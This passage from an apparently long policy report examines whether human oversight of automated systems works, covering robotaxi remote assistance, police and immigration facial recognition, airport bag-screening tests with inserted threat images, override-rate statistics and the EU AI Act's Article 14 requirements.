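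This arrangement does not replace a person watching for a sudden hazard. A Waymo car, for example, braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

Waymo (2026) said that it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. China long required about one for every three but has since loosened the rule, according to a post on the website Human Progress. Waymo's ratio rules out constant remote driving. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which is at most 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. That is still enough for staff to answer several short questions per ride, so the ratio doesn't prove the post's claim that the cars handle the vast majority of situations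 alone.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff intervene, but all except Aurora and Tesla gave figures for delays. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. May Mobility's average was 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst case was 500. At 35 mph, a car travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay could matter if someone is driving the car remotely, but much less if they are advising a car that has already stopped.

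The most informative case so far occurred in January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the agent wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out, but nobody was hurt, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

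Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had received outdated information. A missing licence seems unlikely because the agent worked in Michigan, and Waymo's exemption from holding a US licence covers its overseas staff. Outdated information is also a poor explanation, because the car and the bus had both stopped and the delay was a fraction of a second. Companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software followed the agent's wrong answer.

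Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office also announced plans for legislation that would set standards for delays and require companies to report more. No federal standards currently govern remote assistance.

### Mistakes that can be reversed, if anyone notices

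A wrong decision at a border gate is usually less urgent than one on the road. If the authorities later discover that a traveller entered on someone else's passport, they can sometimes find and remove the traveller, whereas nothing could undo the crash in Tempe.

But someone has to discover the mistake. Herzberg was visible in the road to anyone who looked, and her death led investigators to reconstruct the crash second by second. A false match at a gate gives no comparable sign that something is wrong, even to an officer who watches the screen constantly.

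Uber's new driver camera would therefore help less at a gate. It could show that an officer was watching a phone instead of the screen, but not whether the officer had compared a traveller's face with the passport photograph or could tell whether they matched. Remote assistance offers a model for referrals, where the machine sends uncertain cases to a person. It does not help with a confident false match, because the machine would not refer it.

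The officer could also be blamed long afterwards. If an impostor committed a serious crime, investigators might find that both photographs had been on the officer's screen for a second or two. British guidance that officers are not responsible for gate errors offers some protection, but the public might still blame the person who was watching.

A wrongful entry, unlike a crash, can sometimes be reversed, so a border agency could check travellers after admitting them. Skilled examiners could compare the gate images of a random sample of accepted travellers with their passport photographs later that day, without a queue or a two-second limit. The agency would have to store the images and have a way to find anyone it had wrongly admitted.

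## Police facial recognition: officers checking alerts before a stop

In live facial recognition, police cameras film a public place and software compares each passing face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. If a comparison scores above a set threshold, the system sends an alert with both images. Before anyone acts on the alert, an officer compares the images and decides whether colleagues should stop the person. Police call this step adjudication.

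As with the galleries behind contactless gates, a longer watchlist means that more innocent passers-by will match somebody on it. A false match at a gate opens it without alerting anyone, but on the street it raises an alert, so an officer has a particular person to consider and two images to compare. Police don't notice a false non-match, when a wanted person walks past the camera and the software doesn't recognise them. Kent Police policy is to delete the template of a face that matches nobody "automatically and immediately". This protects privacy, but it leaves the force with no record of whom the system missed.

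An officer who checks alerts does much the same job as a referrals officer at a border. Police experience is therefore better evidence about reviewing refusals than about catching wrong acceptances.

### The London trials

The most detailed public account of officers checking alerts is *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). Fussey and Murray observed six trials between June 2018 and February 2019, mostly from the control room, and analysed 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 alerts and decided to stop the person in the other 26, but lost four of those people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight had been correctly matched to the watchlist.

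| Trial | Alerts | Officers rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford (two trials) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Human review did prevent some unnecessary stops, but it is unclear how many, because nobody checked the identities of the people behind the 16 rejected alerts. If every rejection was right, officers caught 16 of 30 wrong matches, excluding the four people they lost. Some of these errors were easy to spot, since two rejected alerts had matched people of different sexes and another had matched people of different ethnicities.

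Officers were supposed to accept a match only if it was more likely than not to be right. If they had judged this well, more than half of their stops should have found the right person, but only 36% did. With only 22 stops, chance could explain the shortfall.

The officers' judgement seems to have changed during the trials. They accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong, and first rejected one midway through the third trial. From then on they rejected 16 of 35 alerts, and they stopped the right person seven times out of 15. Each stop ended with an identity check, usually of a document and sometimes of fingerprints, so officers soon learned whether the match was correct. They may well have become more sceptical because of this feedback, but the watchlists, locations and equipment also changed between trials.

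In briefings, commanders told officers never to treat an alert as proof of identity, but one commander also told them that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Fussey and Murray criticised what they called a presumption to intervene. In one Romford case, officers in the control room disagreed about a match, and their policy was to attempt a stop whenever opinion was split.

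That policy had some merit. In Soho, one officer was concluding that an alert was probably wrong because of an age difference, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the person, who turned out to be wanted. In Romford, the control room rejected an alert that officers on the street had also received on a handheld device. They stopped the person anyway, and the match was correct. If two officers had needed to agree, as under the two-person check in the EU's AI Act, both wanted people would probably not have been stopped.

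### What a higher threshold would have done

The London trials set the threshold for an alert at a score of 0.55. Among the 37 alerts that Fussey and Murray analysed in Soho and Romford, all nine people whom officers wrongly stopped had scores of 0.60 or below, and six of the eight whom they rightly stopped had scores of 0.61 or above. A threshold of 0.61 would therefore have prevented all nine wrong stops, but also two of the right ones.

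At a threshold of 0.61, the system would have raised seven alerts instead of 37. Six of those seven were for people on the watchlist, and officers rejected the seventh. The stricter setting would have prevented all nine wrongful stops that human review failed to prevent, but it would also have missed two wanted people.

These numbers are small, and a threshold chosen after seeing the results will look better than it would in a new trial. Even so, the person who set the threshold seems to have had more influence over wrongful stops than the officers who compared the faces.

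### Twelve false alerts in a year

The technology has improved greatly since those trials. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year in which more than three million faces passed the cameras, or fewer than one per 250,000 faces. None of the 12 led to an arrest. The force now sets its threshold at 0.6 or higher, typically 0.64, although scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable.

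The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the system for the police in 2023. At a threshold of 0.6, it recognised about 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, it raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 passers-by. At that rate, three million faces would produce 500 false alerts, so a stricter threshold probably explains much of the drop to 12. A stricter threshold would also make the system miss more than 11% of wanted people, but the force's headline figures don't include the number missed.

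The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that police arrested 962 people after live facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, and that the system raised ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged. Human review therefore spared at most four people a stop, and fewer if officers failed to find some of them. Ten cases are too few to show whether officers have become better or worse at spotting false alerts since 2019.

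If each arrest followed an alert, only about 1% of alerts were false. Such a low rate is very good for the public, but it makes the reviewing officer's job harder. Officers have much less reason to doubt an alert now than in 2019, when they had good reason to doubt any of them, and laboratory experiments suggest that seeing a machine's answer makes people more likely to agree with it.

The share of alerts that officers need to correct also depends on where the cameras are. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The rate of false alerts per face scanned was close to the Metropolitan Police's. But if hardly anyone on the watchlist passes the camera, most alerts will be false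 even when the software is very accurate.

Eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were black. The force cites the National Physical Laboratory's finding that the system is balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds it uses. Chance is a poor explanation unless black people made up a large share of those scanned. If everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be black about 0.3% of the time if black people were a third of passers-by, and about 5% of the time if they were half.

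The laboratory's finding could still be correct. The software is more likely to confuse people of the same ethnicity, so a watchlist that contains many black people exposes black passers-by to more chances of a false match, even if the software is equally accurate for each pair of faces. The police could settle whether this is happening by publishing the ethnic make-up of their watchlists and of the people they scan. An officer who reviews one alert at a time cannot see whether black people are falsely matched more often.

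### Four people and one wrong match in Detroit

Police also use retrospective facial recognition, which means running a search after a crime with a photograph from a security camera. Officers have more time than in a live operation, but the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows that extra time does not guarantee a better check. Kashmir Hill described the case in The New York Times in 2020.

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop. An examiner at the Michigan State Police later ran a poor-quality still from the shop's video through a database that included driving licence photographs. The examiner picked Williams's photograph from the results and sent it to Detroit police, warning that it was a lead and not grounds for an arrest. The examiner had no evidence about who the thief was beyond the comparison of the two images.

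A Detroit detective then had Williams's photograph placed in a line-up of six. A security contractor who had not been in the shop during the theft, and knew the thief only from the same video, chose Williams. This repeated the comparison that the software and the examiner had already made, although it was formally an independent identification. Because the software had picked Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, the contractor could easily make the same mistake. Police did not find out where Williams had been on the day of the theft.

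A magistrate issued a warrant, and officers arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his family. He spent about 30 hours in custody. During questioning he held the still from the video next to his own face, and the detectives could see that it showed someone else.

An examiner, a contractor, a detective and a magistrate each had a chance to stop the arrest, but all the evidence they had came from the video. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a line-up that follows from one without other evidence. This addresses the main failure better than requiring another person to look at the same image.

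British police have had similar problems. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) covers a November report by the police inspectorate. The report found that some investigators did not know that search results were "intelligence rather than evidence", and some acted on possible matches without enough further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces.

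### When a phone match meets a birth certificate

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. US Customs and Border Protection began using it in early May 2025, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) got access on 20 May, according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants*. ICE also planned to give an app to local police it has deputised, who work for more than 1,000 agencies according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Officers would photograph people, search federal identity records and use the results to help decide whether someone can be removed from the country.

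In the London trials, an identity document or a fingerprint showed whether a match was right. ICE may instead let a match override such evidence. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match in the app as a "definitive" determination of someone's status and had said that an officer could disregard evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate.

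It is reasonable not to accept every document at face value, since a birth certificate, for example, has no photograph and could belong to someone else. But a face match can also be wrong, especially when the software searches millions of records using a picture taken outdoors. If the officer may treat the match as definitive, the person being checked has no way to correct a mistake. Fingerprints would be a better way to resolve a conflict between the document and the match, because they do not depend on the same face comparison.

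The app also combines two questions, who the person is and whether they may stay in the country. An officer can help establish who the person is by comparing the faces carefully. But whether the person may stay depends on the record, and the two photographs would not show that the record is out of date.

British police are adopting handheld apps too. According to West Yorkshire Police documents, officers were expected to have one in 2026, although the force told Liberty Investigates that it had not set a date (*Police expand use of facial recognition apps*). With a phone, the same officer chooses whom to scan, reviews the result and decides what to do, without a colleague in a control room who could disagree.

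### Britain's October 2026 rules for immigration enforcement

Immigration Enforcement tested live facial recognition at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. The first three-day trial scanned 2,038 faces and produced no matches. A second trial scanned 5,474 faces and produced two alerts and one arrest, according to The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force*. Two alerts are too few to judge how well officers review them.

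An earlier version of the Home Office policy limited facial recognition to ports and two groups: people returning in breach of a deportation order, and people wanted on a warrant for an immigration crime. The version published on 8 October 2026 also covers administrative immigration work, so officers can look for people suspected of civil breaches of immigration law. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) summarises the main safeguards. Officers must have a specific justification for each use, watchlists are restricted, and nobody may take enforcement action solely because of an automated alert. McConvey's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (2026) notes that the rules also set accuracy thresholds.

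In November the Home Office was considering using the cameras at transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). Officers at a port already check people's documents, but at a public event they would stop people who had no reason to expect an immigration check and may not be carrying proof of their status.

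The ban on acting solely on an alert is a sensible minimum, but an officer could satisfy it by glancing at the two images and agreeing with the alert. Whether the rule protects anyone depends on what else the officer has to check. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch objected to the wider scope, saying that looking for people suspected of administrative breaches differs in kind from looking for suspected criminals. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, raised a problem more relevant to the officer's check. Narita pointed to earlier errors in eVisa records and said the Home Office must explain how it finds and corrects such errors before using the data to target people.

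During the London trials on 31 January 2019, the software matched someone correctly, officers accepted the alert, and an identity check confirmed the name. But the courts had already dealt with the case, and the person was no longer wanted. Fussey and Murray count this as a correct match, but the stop was still a mistake. Better face matching by the software or the officer could not have prevented it. The officer needed to check the current record before the stop.

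### What the courts have decided

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to place cameras. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. The judges did not think it was enough to have officers check each match, because people make mistakes in identification too.

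The Metropolitan Police has since won its own case in the High Court. By the force's account, the court found that its policy complies with human rights law and contains clear and effective safeguards. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the 2018–19 trials unlawful, but the force has written a more detailed policy since those trials. The ruling is good evidence that the policy limits officers' discretion, but it does not show how often officers who follow the policy recognise a false match.

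The government now plans a specific law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced compulsory independent testing for bias and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework will also cover public bodies outside law enforcement.

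### Testing the claim that officers decide

Police leaders argue that the technology only makes suggestions. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, says that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, welcomed the proposed law and described the final decision as "a human one".

Officers rejected more than a third of the alerts in the London trials, so they were not simply accepting every match. A wrongful stop can also end within minutes once the person proves who they are, and the absence of arrests from false alerts suggests that these identity checks work. The identity check is probably a stronger safeguard than comparing two images because it brings in new information, but it happens after police have stopped an innocent person.

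It is harder to tell how much the comparison itself contributes today. Counts of arrests and false alerts combine the work of the software, the officer at the screen and the officer in the street. To separate them, a force could publish a few more records for each deployment:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Alerts that officers accepted and rejected before any stop | Whether officers ever disagree with the software |
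| The result of each identity check | How often an accepted alert was wrong |
| A later comparison of rejected alerts by skilled examiners who do not know the first decision | How often officers reject a correct match |
| The score of each alert and the time the officer took | Whether officers look harder at weak matches |
| Alerts for volunteers whom the force has placed on the watchlist | How many people the software misses |

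Fussey and Murray published most of the first two records and the scores for Soho and Romford, so outsiders can check their conclusions. Immigration Enforcement has promised less. The Home Office says it will publish how many people each operation scanned, identified and incorrectly identified, but outsiders could not tell from those figures how many alerts officers rejected.

Immigration Enforcement also deletes the personal data behind an alert within 24 hours, so examiners would have to review rejected alerts the same day. Alternatively, it could test its officers with volunteers who agree to let it keep their images. Some volunteers should be on the watchlist and others should only resemble someone on it, because an officer who accepted every alert would get a perfect score on the first group.

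## Airport bag screening: how operators' detection is measured

Airport screeners, the officers who inspect X-ray images of bags, almost never see a real bomb or gun, so airports can't learn from real threats alone how many the screeners miss. Many airports therefore routinely test screeners with software that adds artificial threats to the images, a technique called threat image projection (TIP).

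### How threat image projection works

A TIP system holds a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. It inserts one of these images into about 1% to 4% of passengers' bag scans, chosen at random. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the same scan again without it, in case the bag also contains a real prohibited item. If it wasn't, colleagues search the bag.

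In threat image projection (TIP), a screener who doesn't respond to an inserted threat image in time gets a message that they missed it, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. The system records each hit or miss, and the hit rate is the share of inserted items that the screener finds. With TIP, screeners also see threat images more often and get feedback that officers monitoring border gates lack.

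The results can affect people's jobs. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A score therefore has to reflect skill more than luck. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined this with 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They measured reliability, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. It rises with the number of images:

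r₂ = *k* × r₁ ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × r₁]

r₁ is the reliability of a score, and r₂ is the reliability of a score based on *k* times as many images. In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, and reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener.

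By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images. The average hit rate had risen, so screeners' scores were closer together and harder to tell apart. Screeners may have become better at finding threats or may have learned to recognise the images in the library, but the data cannot show which explanation is right.

### Whether inserted images predict real detection

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged about a third of a sample of inserted threat images to be unrealistic. If screeners find threats by spotting flaws in the images, their hit rates are a poor measure of how well they detect real weapons.

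A later experiment suggests that the flaws matter less than the choice of bags. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched 600 TIP images among many ordinary ones. In about one TIP image in six, the inserted item lay at an unnatural angle, which made it easier to find. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. But the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out visually simple bags, which shows that it depends heavily on how hard the test is.

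In a covert test, someone working for the airport or a government agency tries to take a real prohibited item through security without the screeners knowing. Buser and colleagues compared 1,184 such tests with the same screeners' TIP scores. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which would mean a detection rate of about 85% rather than 79%.

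TIP can therefore help identify stronger and weaker screeners, but its hit rate overstates how many real threats they would find, because it was higher than the detection rate in covert tests. The evidence is also mixed, as earlier research by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

### Twenty minutes at the screen

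Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them, during which they can do another job at the checkpoint. The limit is a precaution, and Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) write in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* that it lacks clear empirical support. It probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, but the only evidence that it does is a conversation with an airport security expert.

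Tests with professional screeners suggest that many could work for longer than 20 minutes at a time. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners at an international airport were allowed to work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Over four months, the first group's sessions averaged 35 minutes and its hit rate was 85.5%, compared with 85.7% for the other group. With so few people, the results are compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction.

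In the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners had many images to inspect. Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern in a 2016 analysis of sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

These results don't justify long stints at border gates. The screeners in the four-month study could stop when they felt tired, whereas managers at Stansted rostered monitoring officers for an average of 90 minutes. Screeners also spent nearly four seconds on each image and had to decide before moving on, while a monitoring officer may have only one or two seconds per traveller.

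Research on breast cancer screening points to the same difference. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) found that radiologists' performance mostly improved during a session. One suggested reason is that a tumour stays on the image for as long as the radiologist wants to look, while a radar signal disappears, as an impostor at a gate does.

### Rare threats and differences between screeners

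*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which 71 screeners each completed two one-hour tests. Threats appeared in 12.5% of the bags in one test and 50% in the other. Some screeners took a 10-minute break every 20 minutes, while others worked without breaks. Breaks had no measurable effect on detection, but screeners without them reported more distress.

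When threats were rarer, screeners found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. They had become less willing to say that a threat was present. This change developed during the first 20 minutes, even though the researchers had told them how many threats to expect. Telling monitoring officers to watch for impostors may likewise have little effect if their experience at the gates suggests there are none.

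The result also complicates the measurement of sensitivity. The usual measure, d′, was higher when threats were rarer, which would mean that screeners had become better at telling bags apart. Buser considers this implausible and prefers a related measure:

dₐ = √[2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)] × [z(H) − *s* × z(F)]

H is the share of threats found, F is the share of harmless bags wrongly rejected, and *s* allows for bags with threats varying more than bags without them. The experiment gave an *s* of 0.65, but d′ is calculated as if *s* were 1. A border agency that compared tests with different proportions of impostors would also have to check whether *s* was close to 1 before relying on d′.

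Targets in the experiment were still far more common than at an airport. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments that help explain the low-prevalence effect. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects in each image, so they missed some targets by never looking at them.

In the four-month study, differences between screeners explained about five and a half times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, workload and the other measured conditions combined. Border agencies might therefore gain more from testing and selecting officers than from limiting their time at the screen, although they can do both.

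### Remote rooms and automated aids

Some airports have moved screeners from the checkpoint to a quieter room. *Science & Security* (2024), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, summarises a comparison based on 669,168 TIP decisions by 1,706 screeners at one airport. Remote screeners had a higher hit rate but took slightly longer. The data did not include false alarms, so it is unclear whether remote screeners were better at recognising threats or just more inclined to report them.

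This is some evidence that moving a monitoring officer off site does not necessarily make them worse at examining images, although it would still make it harder for them to stop anyone.

Airports are also replacing flat X-ray images with three-dimensional scans that screeners can rotate, according to Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues (2025) in *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search*. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite several experiments in which such scans improved detection.

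Software that marks suspicious items makes a hit rate harder to interpret, because the screener may only be agreeing with an alarm. To measure what the person adds, an airport would have to count separately the threats that the software misses. Every false match at a border gate is also a software miss, because the software has accepted the traveller. Buser and colleagues also cite research showing that people rely more on automation when they are busy, so the airport should test at busy times too.

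### Five kinds of evidence

Bag screening makes it easier to rank the evidence that an agency might offer to show that human supervision works. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| An officer was present | Someone could have responded to an alarm | Whether the officer looked at anyone |
| The officer was active | The officer watched the screen or used the controls | Whether the officer would recognise an error |
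| The system logged overrides | The officer sometimes disagreed with the machine | How many errors the officer missed |
| The officer detected seeded errors, meaning errors that testers introduced on purpose | The share of known errors that the officer caught | How many real errors occur, or how well the officer catches harder ones |
| Outsiders audited the outcomes | Whether the agency's own figures are right, and some errors that nobody noticed | Errors too rare to appear in the audit or too subtle for the auditors |

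A login at a British monitoring terminal shows at most that an officer was present, and a camera like Uber's adds only evidence that the operator was active. Unlike either of these, seeded errors can show whether an officer recognises impostors, because the tester knows the right answer in advance.

Independent testing matters because an organisation can get its own tests wrong. Grover (2016), of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave senators an example in *Aviation Security*. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, had relied on covert tests by its local staff, then hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests at most of the airports. TSA officials said the first results seemed to confirm their concern that local staff had not kept the tests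 secret.

Grover also found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no TIP results in the 2013 financial year. Managers learn little from even a good testing system if they don't receive the results, a problem inspectors also found with records at British gates.

The TSA responded by adding tests run from headquarters. GAO (2019) observed 26 covert tests for another report titled *Aviation Security*. According to Defense Daily, it found that the TSA's inspections office produced good-quality results, but the office that ran screening still could not ensure the quality of its own results.

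An audit of real travellers has a different weakness, because impostors may be too rare to appear in the sample. If examiners recheck 10,000 accepted travellers and find no impostors, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate is one in 1.9 million, as in the earlier lookalike example, they would need to recheck about 5.7 million travellers to have a 95% chance of including at least one impostor. Such an audit could reveal a badly set threshold, but it could not measure how well officers detect rare impostors. Seeded tests run by outsiders would provide the best evidence of that.

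### What an override rate hides

Override rates are tempting evidence because computers can record them automatically. For a monitoring officer, let *p* be the share of accepted travellers who are impostors, H the share of impostors the officer stops, and F the share of genuine travellers the officer stops. Then:

override rate = *p* × H + (1 − *p*) × F

Because *p* is tiny, the override rate is almost the same as F. Suppose that the gates accept 1.9 million travellers, including one lookalike, and that an officer stops 0.1% of the genuine travellers. The officer would make about 1,900 stops if they never recognised an impostor and about 1,901 if they always did, so the override rate would be 0.1% in both cases.

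A very low rate could mean that the gates rarely make mistakes, or that the officer isn't looking, trusts the gates too much or has no practical way to stop anyone. A very high rate could mean that an alert officer is catching a faulty system's errors, or that a poor officer is stopping people whom the gates accepted correctly.

A high reversal rate is normal at the referrals desk. If one refused traveller in 5,000 is an impostor and there is no other reason to refuse entry, an officer who makes no mistakes will reverse 99.98% of the gate's refusals, and an officer who lets everyone through will reverse 100%.

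Bag screening has the same problem. In the four-month study, screeners sent 11% to 12% of bags for a manual search. The researchers could not tell how many of these decisions were wrong, because their data did not show whether a bag contained a prohibited item, such as a knife or a bottle of water.

Agencies should still keep override records. If they also record what happened after each stop, they can calculate how often the officer was right to stop someone. A sudden change in the override rate could reveal a fault or a new instruction from managers. But neither record includes impostors whom nobody stopped.

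### 160 out of 200

Suppose that testers present monitoring officers with 200 seeded false matches, and the officers detect 160 of them, or 80%. If the results are independent, the 95% interval is approximately:

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200) = 0.80 ± 0.055

The true detection rate for errors of this kind is likely between about 74% and 86%. That range reflects only chance variation. If the testers chose pairs of faces that were too easy to tell apart, the rate for real impostors could be well below 74%.

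Differences between officers widen the interval. If 20 officers each take ten tests, and the correlation between results from the same officer is 0.1, the interval is about 72% to 88%. The agency would also know little about each officer, because one who detects eight errors out of ten could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%.

A year without a known impostor provides far less evidence of how well officers detect impostors. Suppose a bank of gates accepts an average of 0.5 lookalikes a year, as in the earlier example of a million crossings. Officers who detect 80% of them would still catch none in about 67% of years, while officers who detect none would catch none in any year. A year without a catch is only about 1.5 times as likely with the second group as with the first, which is hardly any evidence either way.

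An agency should publish both the 80% detection rate and the share of genuine travellers whom officers stop, because officers could detect every seeded error by stopping everyone. If they stopped 1% of genuine travellers at ten busy gates, they would delay 24 people an hour.

### How seeded tests could work at the gates

The closest equivalent to TIP at a border gate would change only what the monitoring officer sees. After the gate accepts a traveller, the system would briefly replace the passport photograph on the officer's screen with one of a similar-looking volunteer. An officer who noticed would press the reject button. The system would reveal the test before the gate locked, then show the correct photograph so the officer could check the real traveller.

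The tests would delay travellers little, if at all, but would take some of the officer's time. Ten busy gates handle about 2,400 travellers an hour. At 2.9%, the rate used for bags at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, an officer would see about 70 tests an hour, which would take nearly six minutes if each took five seconds. One test per 1,000 travellers would take only 12 seconds an hour, and the agency could collect 200 results in about 83 hours of monitoring. Judging one officer on 100 tests would take about 42 hours of that officer's time at the screen.

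The agency would have to choose the faces carefully, because pairs that face recognition software has confused would make a fairer test than random strangers, just as ordinary cluttered bags make a fairer test than nearly empty ones. It would also have to replace the photographs regularly so that officers didn't learn them. The airport that Buser and colleagues examined replaced at least 10% of its TIP images each year, and its hit rate still rose.

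Screen tests cannot show whether anyone would physically stop an impostor. Testing that would require volunteers to carry other people's passports through gates set to accept them. At 15 seconds each, 200 volunteers would take 50 minutes at one gate, or five minutes across ten. Most of the work would fall to staff, who would have to recruit the volunteers, get legal permission and meet any volunteers the officers missed before those volunteers left the hall.

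An agency would need to test officers with both inserted images and volunteers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through threat image projection (TIP) may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no inserted image. Monitoring officers could similarly come to treat every suspicious face as a test. Occasional volunteers would give them a reason to keep checking the real traveller.

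Frontex already recommends security tests of the gates, and an agency could add these tests of its officers. It might reasonably object that publishing a low detection rate would encourage impostors. GAO faced a similar problem and put sensitive details of the TSA's tests in a restricted report, while Grover told senators in public that the TSA's own results had probably been too favourable.

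## What the law counts as human oversight

Neither European nor British law clearly requires an agency to test its officers with seeded false matches. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists what a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do, but it may not apply to ordinary e-gates. The test in data protection law is whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision, and that law mainly protects people whom a machine has turned down.

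### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act places its main duty on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

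| Ability in Article 14 | What it could mean for a monitoring officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Knowing which faces the algorithm confuses, and noticing a faulty gate |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that people tend to agree with a gate that has already found a match |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing how a similarity score relates to the threshold |
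| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Rejecting a traveller whom the gate has accepted |
| Intervene, or halt the system safely | Closing the gates without trapping anyone inside |

Article 14 sets no minimum time for each decision and no share of errors the overseer must catch. A gate with a clear display, a lock and a stop button could arguably meet the whole list even if its monitoring officer had one second per traveller and never stopped an impostor. A court could read the article more strictly, because it requires oversight to be effective and to aim to prevent or minimise risks. On that reading, a gate that admits people faster than anyone can check them would fail even with good controls.

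The law's mention of automation bias adds little protection. The provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not change what they do. In Fysh and Bindemann's study, wrong labels misled students even after a warning.

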